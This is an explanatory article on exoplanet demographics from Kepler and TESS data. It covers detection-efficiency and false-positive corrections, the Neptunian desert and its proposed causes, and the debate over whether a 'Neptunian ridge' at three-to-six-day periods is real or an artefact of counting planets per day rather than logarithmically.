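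Astronomers can calculate the chance that a planet transits from the geometry of its orbit, but they have to test their search to measure the chance of detecting the transit. Kunimoto and Matthews (2020), in *Searching the Entirety of Kepler Data. II*, added an artificial transit signal to the light curve of each of 96,280 Kepler stars and ran their search to see which ones it recovered. Such tests can considerably change the estimate of how common planets are. Early Kepler studies assumed that the search found half of the signals at its detection limit, but later tests showed that it found only 19.8%, so each planet found at that limit represents about five transiting planets rather than two.

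The correction for false positives works similarly. If a candidate has a 5% chance of being an eclipsing binary and a 10% chance of being noise, it counts as 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86 of a planet. Bryson, Coughlin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* by making four catalogues of varying strictness from the same Kepler data. Their planet rates agreed only after the correction. The test covered small planets with periods of 50 to 400 days, where noise causes many false signals. The correction matters less for the larger planets on short orbits that RAVEN finds.

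### Why a list of validated planets is not enough

These corrections work only if astronomers can calculate the chance that a planet would have entered the catalogue. With an automated search, they can do this by running the same software on artificial planets.

Validation often depends on follow-up observations, and the chance that someone made them is much harder to calculate. Based on Collier and colleagues' pass rates with and without sharp images, a group of stars with such images could appear to have almost four times as many planets as a group with identical planets but no images. The list of validated TESS planets also combines the work of many teams with different programs, limits and targets.

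A list of validated planets can still give reasonable occurrence rates if one team has treated the whole catalogue in the same way. Morton and colleagues did this for Kepler with vespa. When Castro-González and colleagues repeated their own Kepler analysis using only validated planets, the rates were consistent with those from all the candidates.

The *Demographics* studies selected signals almost entirely automatically, except that Cui and colleagues removed 60 by eye. Those were 4.4% of the accepted signals, so any real planets among them would change the total only slightly. Kunimoto and Matthews also inspected their candidates by eye, but could not do the same for tens of thousands of artificial signals. They estimated that the inspection lowered their detection rate by only 1 to 2%.

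### The rates from RAVEN

Cui and colleagues used RAVEN to choose the candidates and to measure how many planets the selection would miss. The first study divides periods of 0.5 to 16 days and radii of 2 to 20 Earth radii into a grid of 100 cells, and estimates a rate for each cell. The team published 6,960 versions of the grid, all consistent with the data, and the spread between versions shows how uncertain each rate is.

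Over the whole grid, the total is about 9.4 planets per 100 FGK stars, of which about 0.4 are hot Jupiters.

The correction for missed planets is much smaller for hot Jupiters than for close-in planets as a whole. The hot Jupiter rate implies about 7,900 hot Jupiters around the 2.1 million stars, or about 18 for each of the 432 candidates. Only 11% of planets with a three-day period around a Sun-like star transit, which accounts for a factor of nine. The remaining factor of two implies that the search and RAVEN together accept roughly half of the hot Jupiters that transit.

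The other 869 candidates, most of them smaller, each represent an average of almost 220 planets. An error in the estimated sensitivity to small planets would therefore change the total of 9.4 considerably, even though random variation in a count of 1,301 is only about 3%.

How the rates change with orbital period depends on planet size. Castro-González's analysis of the published grid implies that planets of 2 to 4 Earth radii are about 3.4 times as common at periods of 5.7 to 11.3 days as at 2.8 to 5.7 days. Planets of 5 to 8 Earth radii are about equally common in both ranges.

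### Comparison with Kepler

In the second *Demographics* study, Cui and colleagues measured how common close-in planets are around F, G and K stars and compared the rates with Kepler's. Cui and Armstrong report that the two surveys agreed bin by bin. This agreement supports the estimate of how many planets RAVEN misses, because Kepler's rates come from a different telescope and different search software. The comparison is not completely independent, since one of RAVEN's two sets of simulated planets follows Kepler's proportions.

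Kepler's own rates also vary between studies. These two give the following numbers of planets per 100 stars at periods under 50 days:

| Planet radius (Earth radii) | Howard and colleagues | Kunimoto and Matthews |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 13.0 ± 0.8 | 25.2 ± 1.5 |
| 4 to 8 | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 1.6 (+0.4, −0.3) |
| Above 8 | 1.3 ± 0.2 | 1.6 ± 0.3 |

The last row includes planets up to 32 Earth radii in the first study and 16 in the second. The studies also used somewhat different stars, but the rates for planets of 2 to 4 Earth radii differ by far more than their stated uncertainties. Kunimoto and Matthews suggest that errors in the measured sizes of stars caused much of the difference between older and newer rates. Before Gaia, these errors were often around 40%, enough to move many planets from just above 2 Earth radii to below it. The newer radii typically have errors of about 8%.

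RAVEN's survey found no significant difference between F and K stars, which seems to conflict with Kepler's results. Kunimoto and Matthews divided Kepler's stars at the same temperatures and found 0.26 planets per F star, 0.67 per G star and 1.20 per K star for radii of 1 to 2.8 Earth radii and periods under 200 days.

However, many of the planets in the Kepler result are outside RAVEN's range because they are smaller than 2 Earth radii or have periods longer than 16 days. Kepler's trend was also less clear for larger planets. At 2.8 to 4 Earth radii, F stars still had fewer planets, but G and K stars had similar rates. Howard and colleagues found that planets of 2 to 4 Earth radii were seven times as common around their coolest stars as around their hottest, but most of that coolest group would be too cool for RAVEN's sample. The results may therefore be compatible, though the TESS survey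 does not show that Kepler's trend extends to larger planets very close to their stars.

### The Neptunian desert

The Neptunian desert spans sizes between those of Neptune and Saturn at orbital periods shorter than about three days. On a graph of radius against period, it is roughly a triangle, widest at the shortest periods, with smaller planets below it and hot Jupiters above. Castro-González and colleagues placed its outer edge at 3.2 days for planets of 5.5 to 8.5 Earth radii, next to the disputed excess of planets at periods of 3 to 6 days.

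Kunimoto and Matthews found no planets of 5.7 to 8 Earth radii with periods of 0.8 to 3.1 days among the 96,280 stars they studied. Large planets on short orbits should be among the easiest to find, so search methods do not explain the shortage.

RAVEN searched more than 20 times as many stars and found 108 candidates in the desert. After correcting for missed planets, the Warwick team estimates that planets are about a hundred times rarer there than at surrounding sizes and orbital periods (Cui and Armstrong).

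For planets of 5.5 to 8.5 Earth radii, Cui and Armstrong fitted a curve in which the occurrence rate rises steeply but not abruptly with orbital period, then levels off after about four days. In the steep part, halving the period divides the rate by about 5.3 (uncertainty range 4.4 to 6.5). The rates are measured over equal logarithmic intervals of period, so the interval from one to two days is as wide as the one from two to four. The second *Demographics* study found that the radius at the desert's lower edge grows roughly as the square root of the period.

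### Loss of atmosphere

One explanation is that starlight removed the atmospheres of planets that once occupied the desert, a process called photoevaporation. X-rays and ultraviolet light heat a close planet's upper atmosphere to 5,000 to 10,000 K, and gas escapes into space, leaving a smaller planet or just the core.

Stars emit most strongly at these wavelengths for roughly their first 100 million years. Owen and Lai (2018), in *Photoevaporation and High-Eccentricity Migration Created the Sub-Jovian Desert*, calculated which atmospheres would last that long. They reproduced the lower edge of the desert for planets with cores of 10 to 14 Earth masses and gas no more massive than the core. Planets on shorter orbits keep less gas and so end up smaller.

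The same process cannot explain the upper edge. For a planet that is mostly gas, the time needed to remove the atmosphere is roughly proportional to

(distance from star² × planet mass²) ÷ planet radius³

Giant planets of different masses have similar radii, so the lowest mass that can survive is proportional to 1 ÷ distance. By Kepler's third law, this is the same as period^(−2/3). The upper edge begins at a period of about three days and 0.1 Jupiter masses. At half a day, the minimum would therefore be

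0.1 × 6^(2/3) ≈ 0.33 Jupiter masses

This is close to Saturn's mass. If photoevaporation alone had created the desert, many planets with masses between Saturn's and Jupiter's should orbit at very short periods, but surveys have found few.

Observations of escaping gas support the same conclusion. In *The Upper Edge of the Neptune Desert Is Stable Against Photoevaporation* (2022), Vissapragada, Knutson and colleagues observed seven gas-rich planets near the desert at a wavelength that helium absorbs. Escaping helium blocks extra light during a transit, and the amount blocked indicates how fast the planet is losing gas. The team clearly detected helium from three planets, found weak signs from two, and saw none from the other two.

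For five of the planets, the results implied that an average of about 41% of the energy available from their stars' high-energy radiation went into removing gas. Even if that efficiency lasted throughout a planet's life, photoevaporation would be too weak to create the upper edge. The team left two planets out of the average because they seemed to be losing much less gas than predicted, so including them would have strengthened the conclusion.

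### Tidal disruption

Another explanation is that the star's gravity destroys planets as they arrive. A planet that forms far from its star can move inward through high-eccentricity migration, in which another planet or star stretches its orbit until it passes very close to its host star. On each pass, the host star's gravity deforms and heats the planet. This uses up orbital energy, so the orbit shrinks and becomes circular.

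The planet's angular momentum stays nearly constant, so its final distance from the star is about twice its original closest approach. A planet that comes too close breaks apart. The minimum safe distance is

η × planet radius × (star mass ÷ planet mass)^(1/3)

where η is a number that depends on the planet's structure and on how the encounter unfolds. Doubling this distance and applying Kepler's third law gives the shortest period at which a planet can settle:

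shortest period ≈ 0.39 days × η^(3/2) ÷ √(planet density in g/cm³)

The star's mass cancels out, so the orbital period depends only on η and the planet's density. With η = 4.5, a planet as dense as water could settle into a 3.7-day orbit, and one four times as dense into a 1.9-day orbit.

In *The Neptunian ridge as a natural outcome of high-eccentricity tidal migration*, Castro-González, Bourrier and colleagues (2026) combined this limit with the measured masses and radii of known planets and reproduced the slope of the desert's edge between 1.8 and 6 Earth radii. The theory predicts the edge's position less well than its slope, since the team chose η = 4.5 to match the position. Earlier simulations of planets like Jupiter gave η = 2.7, which would put the limit for a planet as dense as water at 1.7 days instead of 3.7.

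High-eccentricity migration could also explain the desert's lower edge, since both it and photoevaporation can produce roughly the right shape. Owen and Lai attributed the lower edge to photoevaporation and the upper edge to tidal disruption. Other evidence suggests that high-eccentricity migration played at least some part. Neptune-sized planets just outside the desert often have orbits strongly tilted relative to their star's equator, as expected if another body disturbed them. They also tend to orbit stars rich in heavy elements, which more often have massive planets that could cause such a disturbance.

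### The planets inside the desert

Tidal disruption may also explain the few planets found in the desert, which could be the cores of giant planets that lost most of their gas. Astronomers have measured the densities of a few dozen of them, and most are between 1 and 10 g/cm³, higher than those of similar planets on longer orbits.

Zanazzi, MacLeod and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Tides during High-Eccentricity Migration produces the Hot Jupiter Pile-up*, simulated how this could happen. A close pass makes the planet oscillate so strongly that waves near its surface move faster than sound. The resulting shocks heat the gas and can drive it away, and repeated passes could leave only the core. In simulations of a single pass, planets lost gas this way only at distances where η was 2.2 or less.

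Tidal heating might also destroy many Neptunes before their orbits become circular. For a planet like Jupiter, circularising the orbit releases about as much energy as is needed to pull the planet apart. Neptunes are held together more weakly, and calculations in *The Neptunian Final Parsec Problem* (2026) show that the heat can easily destroy them. Some may survive because the heat stays in their outer layers. Others may have started as larger planets. *Discovery of an Inflated Hot Neptune* (2026) proposes that TOI-2195 A b, which lies just outside the desert, is the remnant of a giant planet that lost much of its mass.

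Astronomers could help test these ideas by measuring the masses of RAVEN's 108 desert candidates. A planet of 5 Earth radii would have a mass of about 23 Earths at a density of 1 g/cm³, but about 113 Earths at 5 g/cm³. On the same orbit, the denser planet would make its star move about five times as fast, so radial velocity measurements could easily distinguish a dense core from a planet that had kept its gas.

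## The dispute over a Neptunian ridge

The Neptunian desert ends at orbital periods of about three days, and astronomers disagree about what lies just beyond it. In a November 2026 analysis of the Warwick team's occurrence rates, Castro-González found a "ridge", a band of periods from about three to six days in which planets of 5 to 8 Earth radii are twice as concentrated as they are farther out. Cui and Armstrong, who helped produce those rates, found that occurrence rises steeply and then levels off, with no such excess.

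The two sides agree on most of the numbers. They differ mainly on whether to measure the concentration of planets per day of orbital period or on a logarithmic scale.

### The ridge in Kepler data

Castro-González and colleagues, including David Armstrong of the RAVEN team, first reported the ridge in their 2024 study of Kepler's final catalogue. For planets and candidates of 5.5 to 8.5 Earth radii, they added up the weights that correct for missed planets, from the shortest orbital period to the longest. The running total stayed almost level up to 3.2 days, rose steeply until 5.7 days, and then rose more slowly. They named the steep part the ridge. The moderately populated region beyond it is called the savanna.

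They then drew a histogram with bins that separated the three regions. The ridge was 8 ± 3 times as dense as the desert and 2.7 ± 0.5 times as dense as the savanna. Its excess over the savanna was 3.5 sigma, or 3.5 times the uncertainty in the difference, and astronomers often treat 3 sigma as the minimum for a detection. However, the team set the bins after seeing where the running total changed slope, which tends to make such an excess look more significant than it is.

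The ridge covers almost the same orbital periods as the hot Jupiter pile-up, a long-known concentration of giant planets at about three to five days. The team therefore suggested that high-eccentricity migration produced both. Planets smaller than 5.5 Earth radii showed no similar excess.

### The excess in TESS data

To test the ridge with a second telescope, Castro-González used the 6,960 versions of the occurrence grid from the first *Demographics* study. The grid's cells set the boundaries at 1.41 to 2.83 days for the desert, 2.83 to 5.66 for the ridge and 5.66 to 11.31 for the savanna, with radii from 5.02 to 7.96 times Earth's. For each version, Castro-González divided the number of planets in each region by the region's width in days, then compared the ridge with the denser of its two neighbours.

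The ridge was 2.05 times as dense as its denser neighbour (uncertainty range 1.61 to 2.57). It was denser than both neighbours in 6,953 of the 6,960 versions (99.9%, equivalent to 3.1 sigma). The savanna was nearly always the denser neighbour, so the result depends almost entirely on the comparison between ridge and savanna. The ridge was 2.14 times as dense as the savanna (1.65 to 2.78).

The same test gave a ratio of 2.31 for giant planets of 10 to 16 Earth radii, which reproduces the hot Jupiter pile-up. It gave 0.58 for planets of 2 to 4 Earth radii, so small planets have no excess at these periods.

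The two surveys differ for planets between the ridge and the pile-up in size. The Kepler study found a clear excess at 8.5 to 10 Earth radii, but the TESS ratio for planets of 8 to 10 Earth radii is only 0.59. The TESS data are too imprecise to rule out an excess there. If there is none, it would be harder to argue that one process created both the ridge and the pile-up.

### Why the scale matters

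Suppose that 100 planets have periods between 2.83 and 5.66 days, and another 100 have periods between 5.66 and 11.31 days. The first interval is 2.83 days wide and the second is 5.65 days wide, so the densities are

100 ÷ 2.83 ≈ 35 planets per day

100 ÷ 5.65 ≈ 18 planets per day

Both intervals contain the same number of planets, but the first is half as wide on a linear scale, so it is twice as dense. On a logarithmic scale the intervals are equally wide, so their densities are equal.

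Cui and Armstrong argue that this accounts for the ridge. The two intervals in the example are the ones Castro-González used. Equal numbers of planets would give a ratio of 2 per day, and the measured ratio was 2.14. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio on a logarithmic scale:

2.14 ÷ 2 = 1.07

The ridge interval contains about 7% more planets than the savanna interval. The uncertainty range for this ratio is 0.82 to 1.39, so the data are consistent with no difference.

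Castro-González had also calculated the ratio from five Kepler studies and took their agreement with TESS as support for the ridge. Cui and Armstrong point out that all the ratios are close to what a flat logarithmic distribution would produce:

| Source of the rates | Ridge ÷ savanna, per day | Expected per day if the logarithmic density is flat | Ridge ÷ savanna, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
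| Howard and colleagues (Kepler) | 1.58 | 1.71 | 0.92 |
| Kunimoto and Matthews (Kepler) | 2.08 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| Castro-González and colleagues, 2024 (Kepler) | 2.16 | 2.06 | 1.05 |
| First *Demographics* study (TESS) | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Cui and Armstrong (TESS) | 1.82 | 2.00 | 0.91 |

The expected value varies because the studies divided the periods differently. The other two Kepler studies give logarithmic ratios of 0.80 and 1.21, also consistent with 1. Earlier Kepler studies used logarithmic bins, which would explain why none of them reported a ridge.

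For the last row of the table, Cui and Armstrong recalculated the TESS rates for 5.5 to 8.5 Earth radii, the range in which the 2024 study had found the ridge. The logarithmic ratio was 0.91 (0.75 to 1.12), and only 33% of the versions consistent with the data had any excess in the ridge. One reason is that planet rates are still rising from the desert's low levels in the inner part of the ridge interval, from 2.83 to 4 days.

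They also tested only the most populated part of the ridge, at orbital periods of 4 to 5.66 days. This choice favours finding an excess, but the ratio was only 1.15 (0.92 to 1.45), or 0.6 sigma above 1.

### A simulated desert with no ridge

Cui and Armstrong then simulated 10,000 planets with periods from 0.5 to 50 days and sizes from 1 to 16 Earth radii, both spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They removed 99% of the planets inside the desert and added no excess anywhere else.

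When they plotted the planets of 5.5 to 8.5 Earth radii per day of period, a peak appeared just outside the desert, followed by a gradual decline. With the boundaries used for the 2024 Kepler data, the simulated ridge was 2.14 times as dense as the savanna, almost the same as the 2.16 from Kepler. (The TESS ratio is also 2.14, but that is a coincidence, since it uses different boundaries.)

The simulation shows that a desert with a flat logarithmic distribution beyond it is enough to produce the reported ridge. Cui and Armstrong assumed the flat distribution in the simulation, so the result is not evidence that the real distribution is flat. The evidence for a flat distribution comes from the measured ratios, whose uncertainties still allow a modest excess or deficit.

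### What the fitted curves show

Castro-González also fitted curves to the TESS rates, and these fits seem at first to be stronger evidence for a peak. A power law, which can only rise, fall or stay level across the whole range, describes the data poorly. If the rates followed a power law, the number of planets in the ridge would equal the square root of the product of the desert and savanna numbers. The measured number was 2.38 times higher, and it exceeded the power-law value in all 6,960 versions.

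This result is the same on either scale, but a plateau can also produce it. If the desert, ridge and savanna intervals contained 1, 5 and 5 planets, the ratio would be

5 ÷ √(1 × 5) ≈ 2.2

The ridge in this example has no more planets than the savanna. The test therefore shows that the rate stops rising so steeply, but not that it falls afterwards.

A broken power law, which has one slope up to a certain period and another beyond it, can describe either a peak or a plateau. Castro-González found that the data supported it about 600 times more strongly than a single power law. The break was at 3.7 days, within the ridge. Beyond it, the density per day fell as the period to the power −1.30 (uncertainty range −2.04 to −0.77).

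Converting the density per day to a logarithmic scale multiplies it by the period, which adds 1 to the exponent. The outer slope then becomes −0.30, with a range of −1.04 to +0.23. That range includes zero, which would mean a flat distribution.

The same conversion explains why the two sides read one of the Warwick team's fits differently. In the second *Demographics* study, Cui and colleagues fitted a broken power law to planets of 6 to 8 Earth radii. The outer slope was +0.31 on a logarithmic scale, with an uncertainty of almost 0.4, and they described this as a levelling off. Castro-González subtracted 1 to convert the slope to a per-day scale, which gave −0.69, and cited the fit as evidence of a peak in the ridge.

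The best of Castro-González's six models was a lognormal curve, which peaks on both linear and logarithmic scales, though at a longer period on the logarithmic one. Castro-González classed the evidence for it over the broken power law as weak, because the data supported it only about six times more strongly.

Cui and Armstrong also found a slight preference for a curve with an added peak, but its highest point was at 6.4 days (4.9 to 8.3), just beyond the ridge's outer edge. The data may therefore have a broad maximum on a logarithmic scale, but that maximum would not clearly match the published ridge.

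### Which scale to use

Neither calculation is wrong, so the dispute depends partly on what counts as an excess. If planets are counted per day of orbital period, a region has an excess unless the next region has enough extra planets to make up for its greater width. With Castro-González's intervals, the ridge would disappear only if the savanna had twice as many planets as the ridge.

Cui and Armstrong consider this an unnatural baseline. The processes thought to shape these planets depend on ratios of periods. For example, doubling the period always reduces the starlight a planet receives by the same factor, whether the change is from 2 to 4 days or from 10 to 20. They argue that, without a reason to expect any particular period to be special, astronomers should start by assuming equal numbers of planets for each doubling of the period.

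They also show the effect of applying the per-day measure to planets of 2 to 4 Earth radii. On a logarithmic scale, these planets become more common up to a period of about seven days and then level off. Per day, the same distribution peaks at about nine days, and nobody has interpreted this peak as a separate population.

The revised version of Castro-González's paper, which the journal accepted in December 2026, includes an appendix with both scales. On the logarithmic scale, the ridge's excess over the savanna is only 0.25 sigma, which agrees with Cui and Armstrong's conclusion that the data show no significant excess on that scale.

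Castro-González maintains that this does not invalidate the per-day excess that astronomers originally used to define the ridge. Astronomers have treated the hot Jupiter pile-up as a real feature for years, although it also flattens on a logarithmic scale, where its excess is 1.19 sigma. This comparison could also be evidence against the pile-up, at least as an excess relative to longer orbital periods.

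The logarithmic scale seems more informative for comparing numbers of planets. Counting planets per day of orbital period produces a peak wherever a steep rise is followed by a flat logarithmic distribution, so the peak could reflect either an accumulation of planets or the edge of a desert. The edge appears on both scales. Castro-González also argues that the planets in the ridge differ from those beyond it, which does not depend on how astronomers count them.

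### Are ridge planets different?

Several studies have found such differences. Among planets of about 4.5 to 8 Earth radii, those in the ridge typically have densities of 1.5 to 2 g/cm³, compared with about 0.5 g/cm³ in the savanna, according to research summarised in *The Neptunian ridge planet WASP-156 b does not have a polar orbit* (2026). Smaller Neptunes do not follow this pattern.

*ATREIDES I. Embarking on a trek across the exo-Neptunian landscape* (2025) reports that planets of 30 to 40 Earth masses and 4 to 6 Earth radii are much more numerous in the ridge than in the savanna. Those in the ridge are unlikely to be savanna planets that simply moved inward, because stronger heating would have made such planets larger and less dense, and losing gas would have made them lighter.

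The largest comparison is *Across the Neptune Landscape* (Abhilash, Bryan and Zanazzi, 2026), which models 215 planets of 10 to 100 Earth masses as solid cores surrounded by gas. It uses each planet's mass and radius to estimate how much of it is gas. Many planets in the savanna have very little gas. Gas fractions vary widely in the ridge, where planets with thick envelopes are much more common.

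If the two groups were alike, a difference that large would arise by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 comparisons. Ridge planets are also heavier overall, but their cores are similar in mass to those of savanna planets, with medians of about 16 and 14 Earth masses. Desert planets have larger cores, with a median of about 23 Earth masses, and little gas.

The findings that ridge planets have more gas and higher densities are compatible because the studies selected different planets. The density comparison covers planets of similar size, so the heavier ones are denser. Abhilash and colleagues selected planets by mass, so their savanna sample includes many small planets of 10 to 20 Earth masses with thin atmospheres.

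Ridge planets in their sample also typically orbit stars with about 1.5 times the Sun's proportion of heavy elements, while savanna planets typically orbit stars with about the Sun's proportion. Ridge planets have fewer close planetary neighbours, and some have elongated or strongly tilted orbits.

These differences fit Abhilash and colleagues' proposal that ridge planets formed far from their stars, where they could collect more gas, and later moved inward on very elongated orbits, a process called high-eccentricity migration. A planet migrating this way would disturb or eject any neighbours. The team suggests that most savanna planets formed near their present orbits.

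The shortest safe period depends on a planet's density, so migrating planets with a range of densities should settle across a band of periods. In their 2026 study of migration, Castro-González and colleagues found that this band follows the ridge. They also found that the dense ridge planets cluster near 1.7 g/cm³, but could not yet explain why.

Not every ridge planet has clear signs of this history. WASP-156 b has a density of about 1 g/cm³, on the dividing line between the two groups, and does not orbit over its star's poles. Migration only sometimes leaves a planet on a tilted orbit, so this one case is weak evidence either way.

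The planets with measured masses are not a representative sample, because astronomers chose which ones to observe. This selection is unlikely to explain why the savanna planets are lighter, because light planets are harder to measure on longer orbits, which should bias the savanna sample toward heavier planets.

A more important limitation is that Abhilash and colleagues took their boundaries, 3.2 and 5.7 days, from the 2024 Kepler study. If planets' properties changed gradually with orbital period, their averages on the two sides of 5.7 days would differ even without a real boundary there. *ATREIDES I* reports that the share of planets on slightly elongated orbits increases from the savanna towards the ridge, and suggests that migration brought planets to both regions but accounts for a larger fraction of those in the ridge.

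Both sides could be partly right if there is such a mixture. The number of migrated planets could decrease with period while the number that formed in place increases, leaving the total roughly flat on a logarithmic scale. The ridge would then have no overall excess, even though many of its planets had a different origin. Conversely, an excess alone would not prove that the planets had a different history.

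### How to settle the question

Any true excess may be easier to find around K stars. When Castro-González analysed the star types separately, the ridge was 2.78 times as dense per day as its denser neighbour for K stars, compared with 1.20 times for F stars and 1.25 times for G stars. Dividing the K-star figure by 2 converts it to a ratio of about 1.4 on a logarithmic scale. Cui and colleagues also saw a bump and a dip in the K-star rates, and their fitted curve for these stars falls after 4.2 days even on a logarithmic scale.

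The evidence is still weak. The K-star ratio differs from the others by less than 1.7 sigma, and Cui and colleagues found only a 1.4-sigma preference for a separate peak around K stars. Smaller samples also make a real excess easy to miss. Castro-González simulated measurements of a ridge 2.14 times as dense, per day of orbital period, as the denser of the two regions beside it. The test reached 3 sigma in 41% of the simulations for all the stars together, but in only 5.5% of those for K stars.

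For all the stars together, the preference for a separate peak over a broken power law is also 1.4 sigma. That is probably generous, because the Warwick team chose the range of 6 to 8 Earth radii after seeing that it gave the strongest signal. The significance should grow roughly with the square root of the number of candidates, so reaching 3 sigma would take about

(3 ÷ 1.4)² ≈ 4.6

times as many. This is in line with the team's own estimate of about four times the present number. The calculation assumes that the current preference reflects a real peak. If it is only random variation, it should fade as the sample grows.

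Castro-González expects PLATO to find about as many planets in its first two years as the main TESS mission. Meanwhile, Cui and colleagues suggest measuring the shapes and tilts of more orbits, which could show how the planets reached their current orbits even before astronomers agree on how many there are.
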